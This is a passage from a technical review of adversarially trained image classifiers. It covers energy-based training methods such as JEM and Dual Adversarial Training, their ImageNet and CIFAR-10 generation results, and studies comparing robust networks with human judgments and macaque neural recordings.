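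On CIFAR-10, JEM reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for the same network design without the energy term. Grathwohl and colleagues kept only the tenth of its generated images about which the network was most confident, and these had an IS of 8.76 and an FID of 38.4. The network was also considerably harder to fool than a standard one, even without adversarial training, though at many perturbation budgets it was easier to fool than adversarially trained networks.

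In one test, similar to the search that Salvatore and colleagues later ran, they started from noise and changed the pixels until a network gave "car" a probability above 0.9. The standard network reached that threshold on unstructured noise, and an ℓ2 adversarially trained network reached it on pictures with some structure but no realistic car. With JEM, parts of a car appeared. The comparison consists of a few pictures, but it fits the idea that a network's gradients on images far from photographs are useful only if it has been trained on such images.

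JEM training tends to collapse. Grathwohl and colleagues reported that their runs regularly diverged and had to be restarted with different settings. *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation* (Knopov, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment. Its best run came within 0.02 points of the original accuracy, with an FID of 44.46. But all four runs, two with SGLD and two with another search method, broke down between epochs 115 and 132. In the runs whose last epoch was logged, accuracy fell to between 12% and 24% during that epoch.

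Knopov also tested whether image energy separated CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of house numbers, which the network was not trained on. Knopov measured the chance that a random house-number photograph gets a higher energy than a random CIFAR-10 picture, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one run it was 0.42 at epoch 85, 0.57 at epoch 105 and 0.50 at epoch 115. So even when a network is trained to have a sensible image energy, that energy may rank images poorly.

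### What adversarial training does to the energy

Robust classifiers make recognisable images even though their training includes no energy term. Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the energy low and flat around real images, and they attributed the classifiers' generative ability to this. An attack searches for a nearby image with a high joint energy for the true label, and training then lowers that energy. Many rounds of this remove the steep slopes near real images. They used this idea to build a training method that attacks the energy itself, which raised the Inception Score of generated CIFAR-10 images from 7.50 to 8.80.

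Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, tried to derive adversarial training from the objective of an energy-based model. To make real pairs of image and label more probable, one changes the weights θ in the direction

∇f_y(x) − ∇f_ŷ(x̂)

averaged over real pairs (x, y) and pairs (x̂, ŷ) that the model itself considers probable. The gradients here are with respect to the weights. Wang and colleagues add and subtract the score of the true label y at the image x̂:

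[ ∇f_y(x) − ∇f_y(x̂) ] + [ ∇f_y(x̂) − ∇f_ŷ(x̂) ]

Averaged over the labels the model gives x̂, the right-hand bracket equals ∇ log p(y | x̂). If x̂ is an adversarial example, this is exactly the step that adversarial training takes. So they describe adversarial training as a biased way of fitting an energy-based model, using attacks on real images in place of the model's own samples. Standard training uses real images as x̂ and never evaluates the network on any other image. They think this is why standard classifiers generate poor images.

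The derivation has a gap, however. The bracket that adversarial training keeps compares two scores at the same image, so anything added equally to all the scores cancels out. Only the bracket that it drops compares one image with another. Adversarial training therefore constrains image energy no more than ordinary training does, whether or not the image is attacked. If robust networks still have a flat energy near photographs, as Zhu and colleagues found, the reason must be how they achieve robustness. For example, weights that make score differences less sensitive to small changes may make all the scores less sensitive.

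Wang and colleagues also used their account to design better searches. They took the CIFAR-10 network that Santurkar and colleagues had used and compared three objectives:

| What the search lowers | IS | FID |
|---|---|---|
| E(x, y) − E(x), a targeted attack | 9.26 | 56.72 |
| E(x, y), minus the class score | 9.77 | 56.26 |
| E(x, y) + E(x) | 9.80 | 55.91 |

The order is as predicted, but the differences in FID are tiny. Santurkar and colleagues had reported an IS of 7.5 for a targeted attack on the same network, so the search settings seem to matter more than the objective.

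Their more surprising result is that a robust network evidently doesn't need class scores to generate images. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 without labels, to match altered copies of the same image. They then generated images by changing a whole batch at once so that its members moved apart in the network's representation. With seeds that didn't depend on class, this gave an FID of 44.86, better than any result from the network trained with labels.

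Mirza and colleagues, whose 2024 work supplied the earlier comparison of seeds, also measured both energies. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that an untargeted attack raises the joint energy of the true label but lowers the image energy. Suppose an attack changes a photograph's class scores from (2, 0) to (1, 4), where the first score is for the true label. The joint energy of the true label rises from −2 to −1, while the image energy falls from −2.13 to −4.05. Since lower energy means higher probability, an adversarial example can be more probable under the network than the original photograph. Mirza and colleagues also found that the gap between the image energies of original and attacked pictures widens when adversarial training begins to overfit, and that the energy varies smoothly around natural images in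 the best robust networks.

### Dual Adversarial Training

Yin and colleagues wanted JEM's direct control of the image energy without its instability. Yin had already used adversarial training in 2022 to learn a separate energy for each class, and reported about the same accuracy as an ordinary robust classifier, with better accuracy when attacks exceeded the training budget. The new method, Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), uses a single classifier. Each round of training works as follows:

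1. Attack a real image within the usual training budget, and compute the classification loss on the result. This is standard adversarial training.
2. Take an unrelated photograph, pick a label at random, and run up to T steps of PGD that raise the score of that label. There is no limit on how far the photograph may move.
3. Compute a second loss that rewards a low image energy for a real image and a high one for the picture from step 2.
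4. Add the two losses and adjust the weights.

The unrelated photographs for ImageNet come from Open Images, a large public collection, from which Yin and colleagues removed images whose labels overlap with ImageNet's classes. RATIO also attacks unrelated images, but it trains the network to assign low confidence to every label for them, while DAT trains it to assign low probability to the images themselves.

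With x for the real image and x_T for the picture made by the search, the second loss is

−log σ(−E(x)) − log( 1 − σ(−E(x_T)) )

The function σ(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which can be read as the network's estimate of the probability that an image is real. The classification loss is the same for the scores (2, 0) and (7, 5), but for a picture made by the search, this loss is 2.24 for the first pair and 7.13 for the second. Training therefore pushes down all the scores of such pictures. A GAN trains its discriminator with a similar loss but uses a second network to generate pictures, whereas DAT uses the classifier's own gradients.

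The σ function also helps to prevent the collapses seen in JEM. Once the network classifies a picture as made by the search, raising its energy further hardly reduces the loss, so training does little to push energies to extremes. Adversarial training of the classifier seems to help as well. On ImageNet, the gradient of the true class's score stayed small throughout training when Yin and colleagues used adversarially perturbed images in the classification loss, and grew by orders of magnitude when they did not. This measurement is better evidence than their proof that adversarial training limits the gradient. The proof assumes a loss on the scores themselves, but the cross-entropy loss they use doesn't change when the same amount is added to every score.

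The first stage of training is ordinary adversarial training, which Yin and colleagues mostly skipped by downloading classifiers that were already robust. The second stage uses both losses and is short, taking less than one pass through the training images for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Many networks rescale activations using averages over each batch, which makes the energy loss oscillate. For those networks, they froze the averages during the second stage. None of the repeated runs with different random seeds diverged.

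### Pictures and accuracy on ImageNet

The table gives results on 256×256 images. The attack is AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and T is the maximum number of PGD steps in the search during training. WRN-50-4 is a wider ResNet, and ConvNeXt-L is a newer design.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Under attack | FID | IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial only | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 | 286.2 |
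| ResNet-50 | DAT, T = 15 | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 | 322.7 |
| ResNet-50 | DAT, T = 30 | 55.96% | 37.14% | 5.28 | 319.3 |
| WRN-50-4 | Adversarial only | 71.25% | 45.86% | 37.33 | 260.2 |
| WRN-50-4 | DAT, T = 30 | 64.45% | 45.84% | 6.23 | 341.0 |
| WRN-50-4 | DAT, T = 65 | 58.78% | 40.74% | 4.94 | 358.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial only | 78.25% | 33.38% | 44.46 | 27.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | DAT, T = 110 | 75.78% | 56.40% | 3.29 | 310.2 |

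The ConvNeXt's accuracy under attack rose mainly because its first stage used ℓ∞ attacks and its second stage used ℓ2 attacks.

Before the second stage, the ResNet-50 reached an FID of 15.12, far better than the 36.0 that Santurkar and colleagues reported, though the two results used different seeds and image sizes. The second stage then more than halved the FID in less than one further pass through the data. That is little time to learn a thousand classes from scratch, so the robust network probably already had most of the necessary features, and the second stage mainly corrected where its gradients led.

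Among the classifiers with adversarial training only, the ResNet-50 was the least accurate on unaltered photographs but generated the best images by FID. The WRN-50-4 was more accurate and harder to fool, but its FID was more than twice as high, so a better robust classifier isn't necessarily a better generator.

Longer searches during training improved the generated images but reduced classification accuracy. Doubling T from 15 to 30 lowered the ResNet-50's FID by 1.6, but it also lowered its accuracy by 5.4 points, on top of the 3.6 already lost. On CIFAR-10, giving more weight to the energy loss had the same effect on a smaller scale. Yin and colleagues think the energy loss makes the representation follow the distribution of images more closely, which may conflict with what classification and robustness require.

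The networks also became overconfident. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. For the WRN-50-4, the error grew from 2.66% before the second stage to 34.74% with T = 65. These figures come from networks trained on slightly smaller images. On CIFAR-10 the error shrank from 3.39% to 1.73%, so the effect depends on the dataset.

Part of the improvement in generated images came from using milder alterations of the training images for the energy loss. Classifiers are often trained on heavily altered images, with patches cut out and colours changed, to make them more robust, but a generator that learns from such images may reproduce the alterations. On CIFAR-10, adding the energy loss lowered FID from 33.04 to 15.35, and using milder alterations only for that loss lowered it further, to 9.07.

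Yin and colleagues list the following purpose-built generators for comparison:

| Generator | Type | Parameters | FID | IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | GAN | 340 million | 6.95 | 203.6 |
| ADM-G | Diffusion | 608 million | 4.59 | 186.7 |
| LDM-4-G | Diffusion | 400 million | 3.60 | 247.7 |
| VAR-d16 | Autoregressive | 310 million | 3.30 | 274.4 |
| DiT-XL/2-G | Diffusion | 675 million | 2.27 | 278.2 |
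| VAR-d30-re | Autoregressive | 2 billion | 1.73 | 350.2 |

(An autoregressive generator builds a picture step by step, basing each prediction on the earlier ones.) The ConvNeXt, with 198 million parameters, matches VAR-d16, beats the two older diffusion models, and makes pictures about five times as fast as LDM-4-G. But DiT-XL/2-G and VAR-d30-re are clearly better by FID, and even these date from 2023 and 2024. DAT's high IS deserves less weight because, as Yin and colleagues point out, the search explicitly raises a classifier's confidence.

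The same network can also explain its decisions with counterfactuals, without a diffusion model. Yin and colleagues compared DAT with RATIO on CIFAR-10, with both methods reaching 0.89 confidence in the target class. RATIO needed an ℓ2 budget of 8, and its images had an FID of 43.18 from real images of the class. DAT needed a budget of only 4, and its FID was 25.53.

### Where images lie and how common they are

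The name "energy-based model" suggests that DAT learns how probable each image is. Yin and colleagues show that, in theory, it doesn't. Write D(x) for σ(−E(x)), and suppose that the search always finds the image with the highest D anywhere. If that highest value is c, the network's reward on searched pictures is log(1 − c). On real images its reward is the average of log D(x), and since D can't exceed c, the best it can do is to set D(x) = c for every real image, common or rare. The total is then

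log c + log(1 − c)

which is largest at c = ½, where the energy is 0. A perfectly trained network therefore gives every real image the same energy. A pose that appears in a thousand photographs of dogs is no more probable to it than one that appears once. Dai and Du describe this type of energy as a way to represent a set, with 0 for members and a large value for everything else.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that unnatural images have a large energy, however. It requires only that their energy be at least 0, so a network that gave every image an energy of 0 would satisfy it too. In practice, training raises the energy of unnatural images because the search is limited to 15 or 110 steps and often stops at a picture that still differs from a photograph. Training then raises the energy of that picture.

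To test how well this works on unfamiliar images, Yin and colleagues measured the chance that a real CIFAR-10 test image scores higher than an image from outside the dataset. They scored each image by either its negative energy or its highest class probability.

| Images from elsewhere | Minus image energy | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.9995 | 0.8922 |
| House numbers | 0.8011 | 0.9609 |
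| CIFAR-100 | 0.8484 | 0.8709 |

The energy identifies noise almost perfectly, whereas Salvatore and colleagues found that ordinary robust classifiers are confidently wrong on noise. It is less reliable at identifying which photographs belong to the training distribution, and does worse at this than the class probabilities, which need no energy training. Generating pictures by lowering the image energy alone, without choosing a class, also gives worse results. With this method, a ResNet-50 on ImageNet had an FID of 18.67, compared with 6.64 when the search raised a class score.

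If the energy doesn't depend on how common an image is, something else must explain why the generated pictures vary, because FID would be worse if they were all alike or mostly odd. Yin and colleagues attribute the variety to the short search, which starts from different photographs and ends in different places instead of converging on a few images with the lowest energy. The choice of starting photographs is therefore important.

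### What the starting photographs supply

To generate a picture, DAT starts from an unrelated photograph and alters it to raise the score of the desired class, as in training, but for a fixed number of steps. The ImageNet results started from 50,000 Open Images photographs that the network had not seen in training. GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive generators don't start from photographs, so their FIDs in the tables aren't directly comparable with DAT's.

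Yin and colleagues tried different numbers of steps for each network and kept the number that gave the best results. For the ConvNeXt with adversarial training, that number was zero, so its FID of 44.46 and IS of 27.3 are the scores of the unchanged photographs. Following its gradients only made the scores worse. The WRN-50-4 raised the photographs' IS almost tenfold but improved their FID only from 44.46 to 37.33. It added features that the Inception network classified with confidence, but the pictures as a whole came hardly any closer to real ones. The ResNet-50 lowered the FID much further, to 15.12.

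After DAT, the ConvNeXt lowered the photographs' score from 44.46 to 3.29. The photographs shared no labels with ImageNet, so nearly all the class-specific content must come from the network. This makes the test stricter in one respect than that of Santurkar and colleagues, whose seeds came from photographs of the target class. But it is also easier in another respect, because a photograph already has sharp edges, plausible lighting and a natural balance of coarse and fine detail, which a generator that starts from noise has to create.

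The number and size of the search steps limit how much a photograph can change. The ConvNeXt takes 36 steps of size 8, so a picture can move by at most 288. An all-black and an all-white picture of this size are 443 apart, so the search could replace nearly everything in the photograph. The ResNet-50 with T = 15 takes 13 steps and can move a picture by at most 104, or about 60 brightness levels per value if the change is even. On CIFAR-10 the limit is only 6.6, or about 30 brightness levels, so much of each starting picture must remain. This is an advantage because the starting pictures come from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, which is also the source of CIFAR-10's pictures.

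Training with far fewer photographs made surprisingly little difference. With 1,000 instead of 300,000, the ResNet-50's FID rose from 6.64 to about 6.9, and its classification accuracy hardly changed. Random cropping produces more varied images from a small collection, but even without it the FID was 8.00, half that of the robust classifier before the second stage.

Yin and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network without unrelated photographs. Every search, in training and generation, started from uniform noise, and the training search took up to 105 larger steps to cover the greater distance.

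| Starting point | Accuracy | Under attack | IS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90.72% | 74.65% | 9.86 | 7.57 |
| Uniform noise | 92.05% | 75.03% | 8.83 | 11.98 |

The pictures generated from noise were recognisable in every class, whereas Mirza and colleagues' robust network had an FID of 357 when it started from noise. Robust classifiers can therefore learn gradients that lead from noise to natural images, but they need training on the images in between. On CIFAR-10, photographs improve the result but are not essential. Yin and colleagues report no run from noise alone on ImageNet, where the pictures have 64 times as many pixels, so it is unclear how close to 3.29 the ConvNeXt could get that way.

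## Experiments comparing robust classifiers with human and monkey vision

Most claims that robust classifiers make recognisable pictures are based on researchers' own impressions or on scores from an Inception network. Neuroscientists and psychologists have tested this more directly by computing images from a network, then asking people what the images show or recording how a monkey's neurons respond. In some of these experiments, image changes computed on a robust network had the intended effect on people and monkeys. In others, robust networks and people often disagreed about images that people label consistently.

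### Changing what people report seeing

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether image changes that alter a robust network's label also alter what people report seeing. They used PGD under an ℓ2 limit to change photographs from nine groups of ImageNet animals, such as dogs, crabs and insects. They computed the changes with four ResNet-50s, one standard and three adversarially trained with budgets of 1, 3 and 10. In an online experiment, 119 people saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose one of the nine animal names for each.

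The main tests allowed changes of up to 30, or about 20 brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random changes of up to 30 hardly affect what people report. Changes computed on the standard network also had little effect. But when untargeted attacks of size 30 were computed on the robust network trained with a budget of 3, people no longer named the original animal in about 90% of answers. With targeted attacks, people chose the target about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target animal within the same budget had no such effect. The untargeted results were nearly the same for viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds.

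The network trained at a budget of 10 was slightly less effective at changing people's answers than the one trained at 3, and the one trained at 1 was much less effective. The image changes had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as those of a second robust network, which was trained in the same way from a different random start.

When the search started from uniform noise, people picked the target 70% of the time, compared with 60% for photographs, although the pictures for some targets were unconvincing. A noise image contains no other animal to compete with the target, and with only nine names to choose from, a hint of fur or a claw may be enough to pick the right one. The percentages therefore measure whether the added features suggest the right class, not whether the result looks like a real animal.

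Gaziv and colleagues call the changed images "wormholes" from one perceived category to another, and conclude that human vision is much more sensitive to small changes than people had assumed. But a change of 30 is not that small. If it is confined to a square of 60 by 60 pixels, it can shift each value by about 74 brightness levels, enough to draw a visible face or leg. A person who then reports a different animal is not making the kind of mistake a standard network makes when imperceptible noise changes its label. The result is more informative about the robust network than about human vision, because the search used no human responses, yet found changes that people read in much the same way as the network did.

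### Attacking single sites in the brain

People's answers don't show whether the brain's internal features resemble the network's. To study this, neuroscientists record from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the brain pathway that primates use to recognise objects. An electrode there often picks up several neurons at once, so researchers refer to recording sites rather than neurons.

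Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, attacked 21 such sites in a macaque monkey. They measured a site's sensitivity as

s(ε) = E[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of | r(x) − r(x + δ) | ] / σ

where r(x) is the site's firing rate for image x and σ is the standard deviation of that rate across ordinary photographs. The same formula works for a single activation in a network. PGD needs a gradient, however, and nobody can compute the gradient of a neuron in a living brain. Guo and colleagues therefore built a model of the sites and improved it over six days:

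1. Take a middle-to-late layer of a robust ResNet-50 with a training budget of 2, and add a linear layer that predicts the firing rate of each site.
2. Run PGD on this model to find the changes to each photograph that should move a site's rate the most.
3. Show the monkey the original and changed photographs in random order and record the responses.
4. Retrain the model on these recordings and repeat the next day with new photographs.

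Changes of size 1 affected the neurons 2.7 times as much on the sixth day as on the second. By the end, the IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than activations in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than those in robust networks. The monkey's true sensitivity may be higher, because the attacks relied on an approximate model of its neurons.

The changes could also overturn a site's apparent preference for a category. At 17 sites, Guo and colleagues took images from the category that produced the weakest response. Changes with an average size of 4 raised the response to the level of the site's favourite category. At size 10, the sites fired 310 times per second on average, compared with 216 for the favourite category. Yet the changed images usually didn't look like members of the favourite category. The robust network was good at finding changes that drive neurons, but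 people couldn't always name those changes. In a separate test, 50 people judged whether two briefly shown images were identical. For changes of size 1, they were right 51% of the time, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing.

Guo and colleagues ask how primate vision can be so stable if its neurons are not. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that this is a paradox only if a few IT neurons determine the perceived category. If the category depends on many neurons, single neurons can be sensitive while the whole system is robust. For example, if a label depends on the average of 100 sites, an attack that moves only one site by three standard deviations moves the average by just 0.03 of that site's standard deviation. The objection seems right. The experiment showed that single activations in robust networks resemble IT sites in their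 sensitivity, but it did not test whether the monkey's perception is as easy to fool as a robust network.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, set a harder task, which was to change some sites without affecting their neighbours. They recorded from about ten sites at a time in three monkeys. On the first day, they showed about 10,000 photographs and fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the responses. Overnight, they computed changes to new photographs, and on the second day they measured the effect. If Δ is the change in the responses of n sites and u is the intended direction (a vector of length 1), the intended effect and the side effect are

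Δ · u  and  ‖ Δ − (Δ · u)u ‖₂ / √(n − 1)

The search made the first as large as possible while keeping the second within a small limit. In the experiments that targeted combinations of sites, the intended effect was typically 2.7 standard deviations of the sites' normal responses. Averaged over the experiments, it was 2.6 times as large as the side effect. The side effects pointed in different directions for different photographs, so averaging partly cancelled them and raised the ratio to 4.9. In one demonstration, a set of changed photographs produced a recognisable version of the MIT logo in the pattern of average responses.

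The model predicted which directions would be easiest to move, but it overestimated the size of the effects and underestimated the side effects. Small errors in fitting the model to the sites can cause a large mismatch by themselves, so this does not necessarily mean that the network uses the wrong features. In a simulation, Gaziv and colleagues replaced the monkey with units from the network itself and fitted the model to them in the usual way. Even with as much fitting data as ImageNet provides, the measured ratio of intended effect to side effect was five times lower than predicted.

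### Predicting neurons and controlling them

Both monkey experiments used images designed with robust networks only, so they can't show how much robustness contributed. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one. For each network, they used 800 photographs to fit a linear model that predicts an IT site's response from the network's activations. The two networks predicted responses to other photographs almost equally well.

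They then used each network to make 11 versions of each of ten photographs, intended to produce responses at a site ranging from weak to strong, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. If a network captures what the site responds to, the measured responses should rise steadily across the versions. The table gives the average correlation between intended and measured responses at the five most reliable sites in each monkey.

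| Images made with | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.855 | 0.711 |

The recordings came from parts of IT that respond strongly to faces. The robust network's images emphasised the outlines of faces, while the standard network's images emphasised textures such as hair and fur. Prince and colleagues also made images for which one network predicted a strong response and the other a weak one. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the actual responses.

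Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger version of the experiment with five macaques, ten networks and several visual areas. Most of the networks again predicted responses to photographs about equally well. Adversarially trained ResNets and vision transformers consistently controlled neurons as intended, so the advantage isn't limited to one network design.

The two-input example from the manifold account shows how models that predict a neuron equally well can differ greatly in how well they control it. Suppose a neuron responds only to x₁, and x₂ is always 0 in natural images. Models with weights (1, 0) and (1, 3) both predict the neuron perfectly on natural images. But a step of length 1 along the second model's gradient raises x₁ by only 0.32, because most of the step changes x₂, which doesn't affect the neuron. The second model would still correctly predict the effect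 of another model's step that changes only x₁. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* reports both effects in the group's experiments. Networks that failed to control neurons tended to add fine-grained patterns that had little effect, yet some of them could predict which images made by other networks would work.

Tests that only measure how well networks predict neural responses give less consistent results. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) found that adversarially trained networks predict responses in V1, an early visual area, better than standard networks do. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (2024) compared many networks and found that robustness to attacks was the only measure that predicted how well they matched neurons' responses to naturalistic images. But *Quantifying task-relevant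 representational similarity using decision variable correlation* notes, in reviewing earlier work, that robust networks still make different mistakes from people. Since networks with different features can predict responses to photographs equally well, the control experiments are better evidence that robust networks share features with the brain.

### Images that a network treats as equivalent

Adversarial training penalises a network for changing its label when people see no change, but it does not directly penalise the network for treating two images as the same when people see them as different.

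To study this mismatch, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers, which are images with different pixels that produce matching activations inside a network. Their search was much like that of Engstrom and colleagues, but it always started from random noise and matched a photograph's activations at various stages of a network. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of random pairs of photographs match each other, and if the network gave both images the same label.

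Each later stage computes its output from the matched stage's output, so the two images remain nearly equivalent for the rest of the network. Feather and colleagues showed metamers from different stages to groups of about 20 people, who sorted them into 16 categories. If a network discards only information that people don't need for recognition, people should recognise its metamers as easily as the photographs. Failing this test shows that the network discards something people use, but passing doesn't make it a good model of vision, because a network that simply copied its input would also pass.

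For all ten standard networks, people recognised metamers from the early stages, but their accuracy fell to near chance at the latest ones, where many metamers looked like noise. Metamers from networks trained without labels were no easier to recognise, and neither were those from networks trained on pictures with altered textures. Training on such pictures makes networks rely more on shape, so a reliance on texture can't be the main reason people fail to recognise the metamers.

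Adversarial training made metamers from late stages much easier for people to recognise in both network designs that Feather and colleagues tested, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. These metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs, and the test probably overstated how recognisable they were because participants had only 16 categories to choose from. Making a standard network's metamers smoother also helped, but less than adversarial training.

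Training with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones gave no such benefit. Kaur and colleagues did make recognisable pictures with a network trained on noisy images, but their noise was far larger. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it moves a photograph by an ℓ2 distance of about 190, whereas a typical adversarial training budget is 3.

More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and metamer recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but mainly because adversarially trained networks scored higher on both than the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified AlexNets that were about equally robust, one that blurs its activations before reducing their resolution and one that begins with filters modelled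 on the primate brain. The blurring network's metamers were much more recognisable, at least at intermediate stages. The benefit of adversarial training therefore seems to depend on something other than how robust the network becomes.

Feather and colleagues also gave each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks mostly failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but did better with those from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 network stages, people recognised the same metamers that other networks did. Many of a standard network's invariances are thus specific to that network, which explains much of the mismatch with human vision. Adversarial training removes some of these invariances.

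Individual people might have such peculiarities too. Nobody can check this by making metamers for a particular person, because that would require access to the activity in that person's brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that these peculiarities are unavoidable in a system that recognises objects, since changes to training and design reduced them considerably in networks.

### Images built to make networks disagree

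Ordinary photographs are a poor way to choose between networks that label nearly all of them alike. Researchers therefore build controversial stimuli, which are images that two networks confidently label differently. At most one network can be right by human standards, so people's answers show which network is closer to human vision.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced the method for image classifiers in *Controversial stimuli* (2020), using gradient steps on the pixels of small images like those in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues summarise the results in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). People tended to agree with the robust network on images made to set it against a standard one, but they often couldn't recognise images made to set two robust networks against each other. These unrecognisable images fit the finding by Salvatore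 and colleagues that even very robust networks confidently label noise. They don't show where people and networks draw the line between two kinds of object, because classifiers never learn to separate objects from meaningless patterns.

In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues therefore built controversial images that contain object-like forms. They used BigGAN as the source of images and searched among its inputs instead of changing pixels directly. BigGAN takes 128 random numbers and a class label, and the search could also mix two labels in any proportion. For networks f and g and classes A and B, it minimised

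−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

which is small only if f is confident that image x shows A and g is confident that it shows B. The search used no gradients. It repeatedly drew 22 candidate inputs, measured how well they did, and shifted its next draws towards the better ones. This avoids the problem of gradient masking.

The four networks were among the most robust available for ImageNet, all adversarially trained under an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. For each of the six possible pairs of networks, Reznik and colleagues used every ordered combination of two from eight classes, including lions, race cars, garbage trucks and container ships. They kept the three most controversial images for each combination, which gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images.

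Sixty people each judged 168 images, so ten people saw each image. They chose between the two labels the networks had given, without knowing where the labels came from, and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often each network matched an individual person's choice on the 504 images built to make that network disagree with one of the others.

| Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Agreement with people |
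|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |

Random guessing would match a person's answer 50% of the time, and the majority choice of the other nine people who saw the image matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Ambiguous images don't explain the networks' results, because the networks matched people 45.3% to 54.5% of the time on images where all ten people agreed. The networks also did no better on answers that people were certain about.

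Agreement was slightly higher on a score that also counts how confident the networks and people were. The score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.148 and ResNet-101 scored 0.102, both clearly above 0, while the two transformers' scores did not differ significantly from 0.

### What the 50% means

Reznik and colleagues used a simulation to check whether searching for images that made networks disagree had guaranteed this outcome. They took one network at a time and generated simulated human answers from its predictions, with enough randomness to match the real differences between people. On the images that targeted it, that network then matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated answers. A network that captured people's average judgments would therefore have done well, even on images built to make it disagree with another network.

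But the design does fix the average of the four figures in the table at 50.0%, whatever people answer. The two networks in a pair always give opposite answers, and people must choose one of them, so if they agree with one network 60% of the time, they agree with the other 40% of the time. The finding is that no network did much better than the others. People did not side with one network significantly more often in any of the six pairs.

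The images made for other pairs avoid this constraint. Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four networks on images built from the other three, and the networks matched people's choices 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. They also tested 17 other robust ImageNet networks that were not used to make the images. These matched people's choices 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, with an average of 67.3%, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, agreement with people was not significantly related to accuracy on ordinary photographs or to accuracy under attack.

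The 14-point gap is the best evidence of a general mismatch between robust networks and people. It doesn't estimate how often the two disagree on ordinary photographs, because Reznik and colleagues chose images on which robust networks disagree. The 17 networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time. People were much more consistent than the networks on these images.

The difference between about 50% on targeted images and 67% on the rest resembles what Feather and colleagues found with metamers. A search aimed at one network finds some errors that are specific to that network and others that also appear in networks the search never used.

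### How the two bodies of evidence fit together

Reznik and colleagues accept the evidence that adversarial training brings networks closer to biological vision, including a 2026 study by Prince and colleagues, which again found that robust networks allow better control of neurons. They argue that this partial agreement can coexist with large disagreements about categories. Adversarial training directly guides where labels should change only within a small distance of each training photograph, while the controversial images can lie anywhere among BigGAN's outputs.

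This explains why robustness doesn't guarantee agreement, but not why Gaziv and colleagues' image changes worked so well at ten times the training budget. The two experiments also had different aims. Gaziv and colleagues pushed photographs a long way towards a class and tested whether people noticed the change, while Reznik and colleagues searched for places where two networks set the boundary between classes differently.

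Suppose a single number describes how car-like a picture is, from −1 for a clear truck to +1 for a clear car. People switch from "truck" to "car" at 0, one network switches at −0.4 and another at +0.4. Moving a picture from −1 to +1 changes all three answers, so this test doesn't reveal the different boundaries. A search for pictures on which the networks disagree returns only those between −0.4 and +0.4. If these are evenly spread, people agree with each network on half of them. A network's gradient can therefore point in a direction that people recognise even though its boundary is in the wrong place.

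The real disagreements are stronger than the one in the example. For the images that Reznik and colleagues display, the networks gave their own label an average probability of 0.99 when choosing between the two labels, so a slight shift of the boundary would not settle these disagreements. The networks must also differ in how they weigh the features in an image, for example when a shape suggests one class and the background suggests the other.

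The studies also differ in the limit used in training. All 21 networks in the November 2026 study were trained or ranked for robustness under an ℓ∞ limit. Santurkar and colleagues used ℓ2 networks to make their main pictures, Gaziv and colleagues used them in their experiment with people, and Guo and colleagues used them for their recordings from IT. Gaziv and colleagues also found that targeted changes computed on ℓ∞ networks shifted people's answers significantly less. So ℓ2 networks might agree with people more often on controversial images. The results for ℓ∞ networks can't settle this, and Reznik and colleagues list the restriction to one kind of robustness as a limitation.

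### Between labelling images and modelling them

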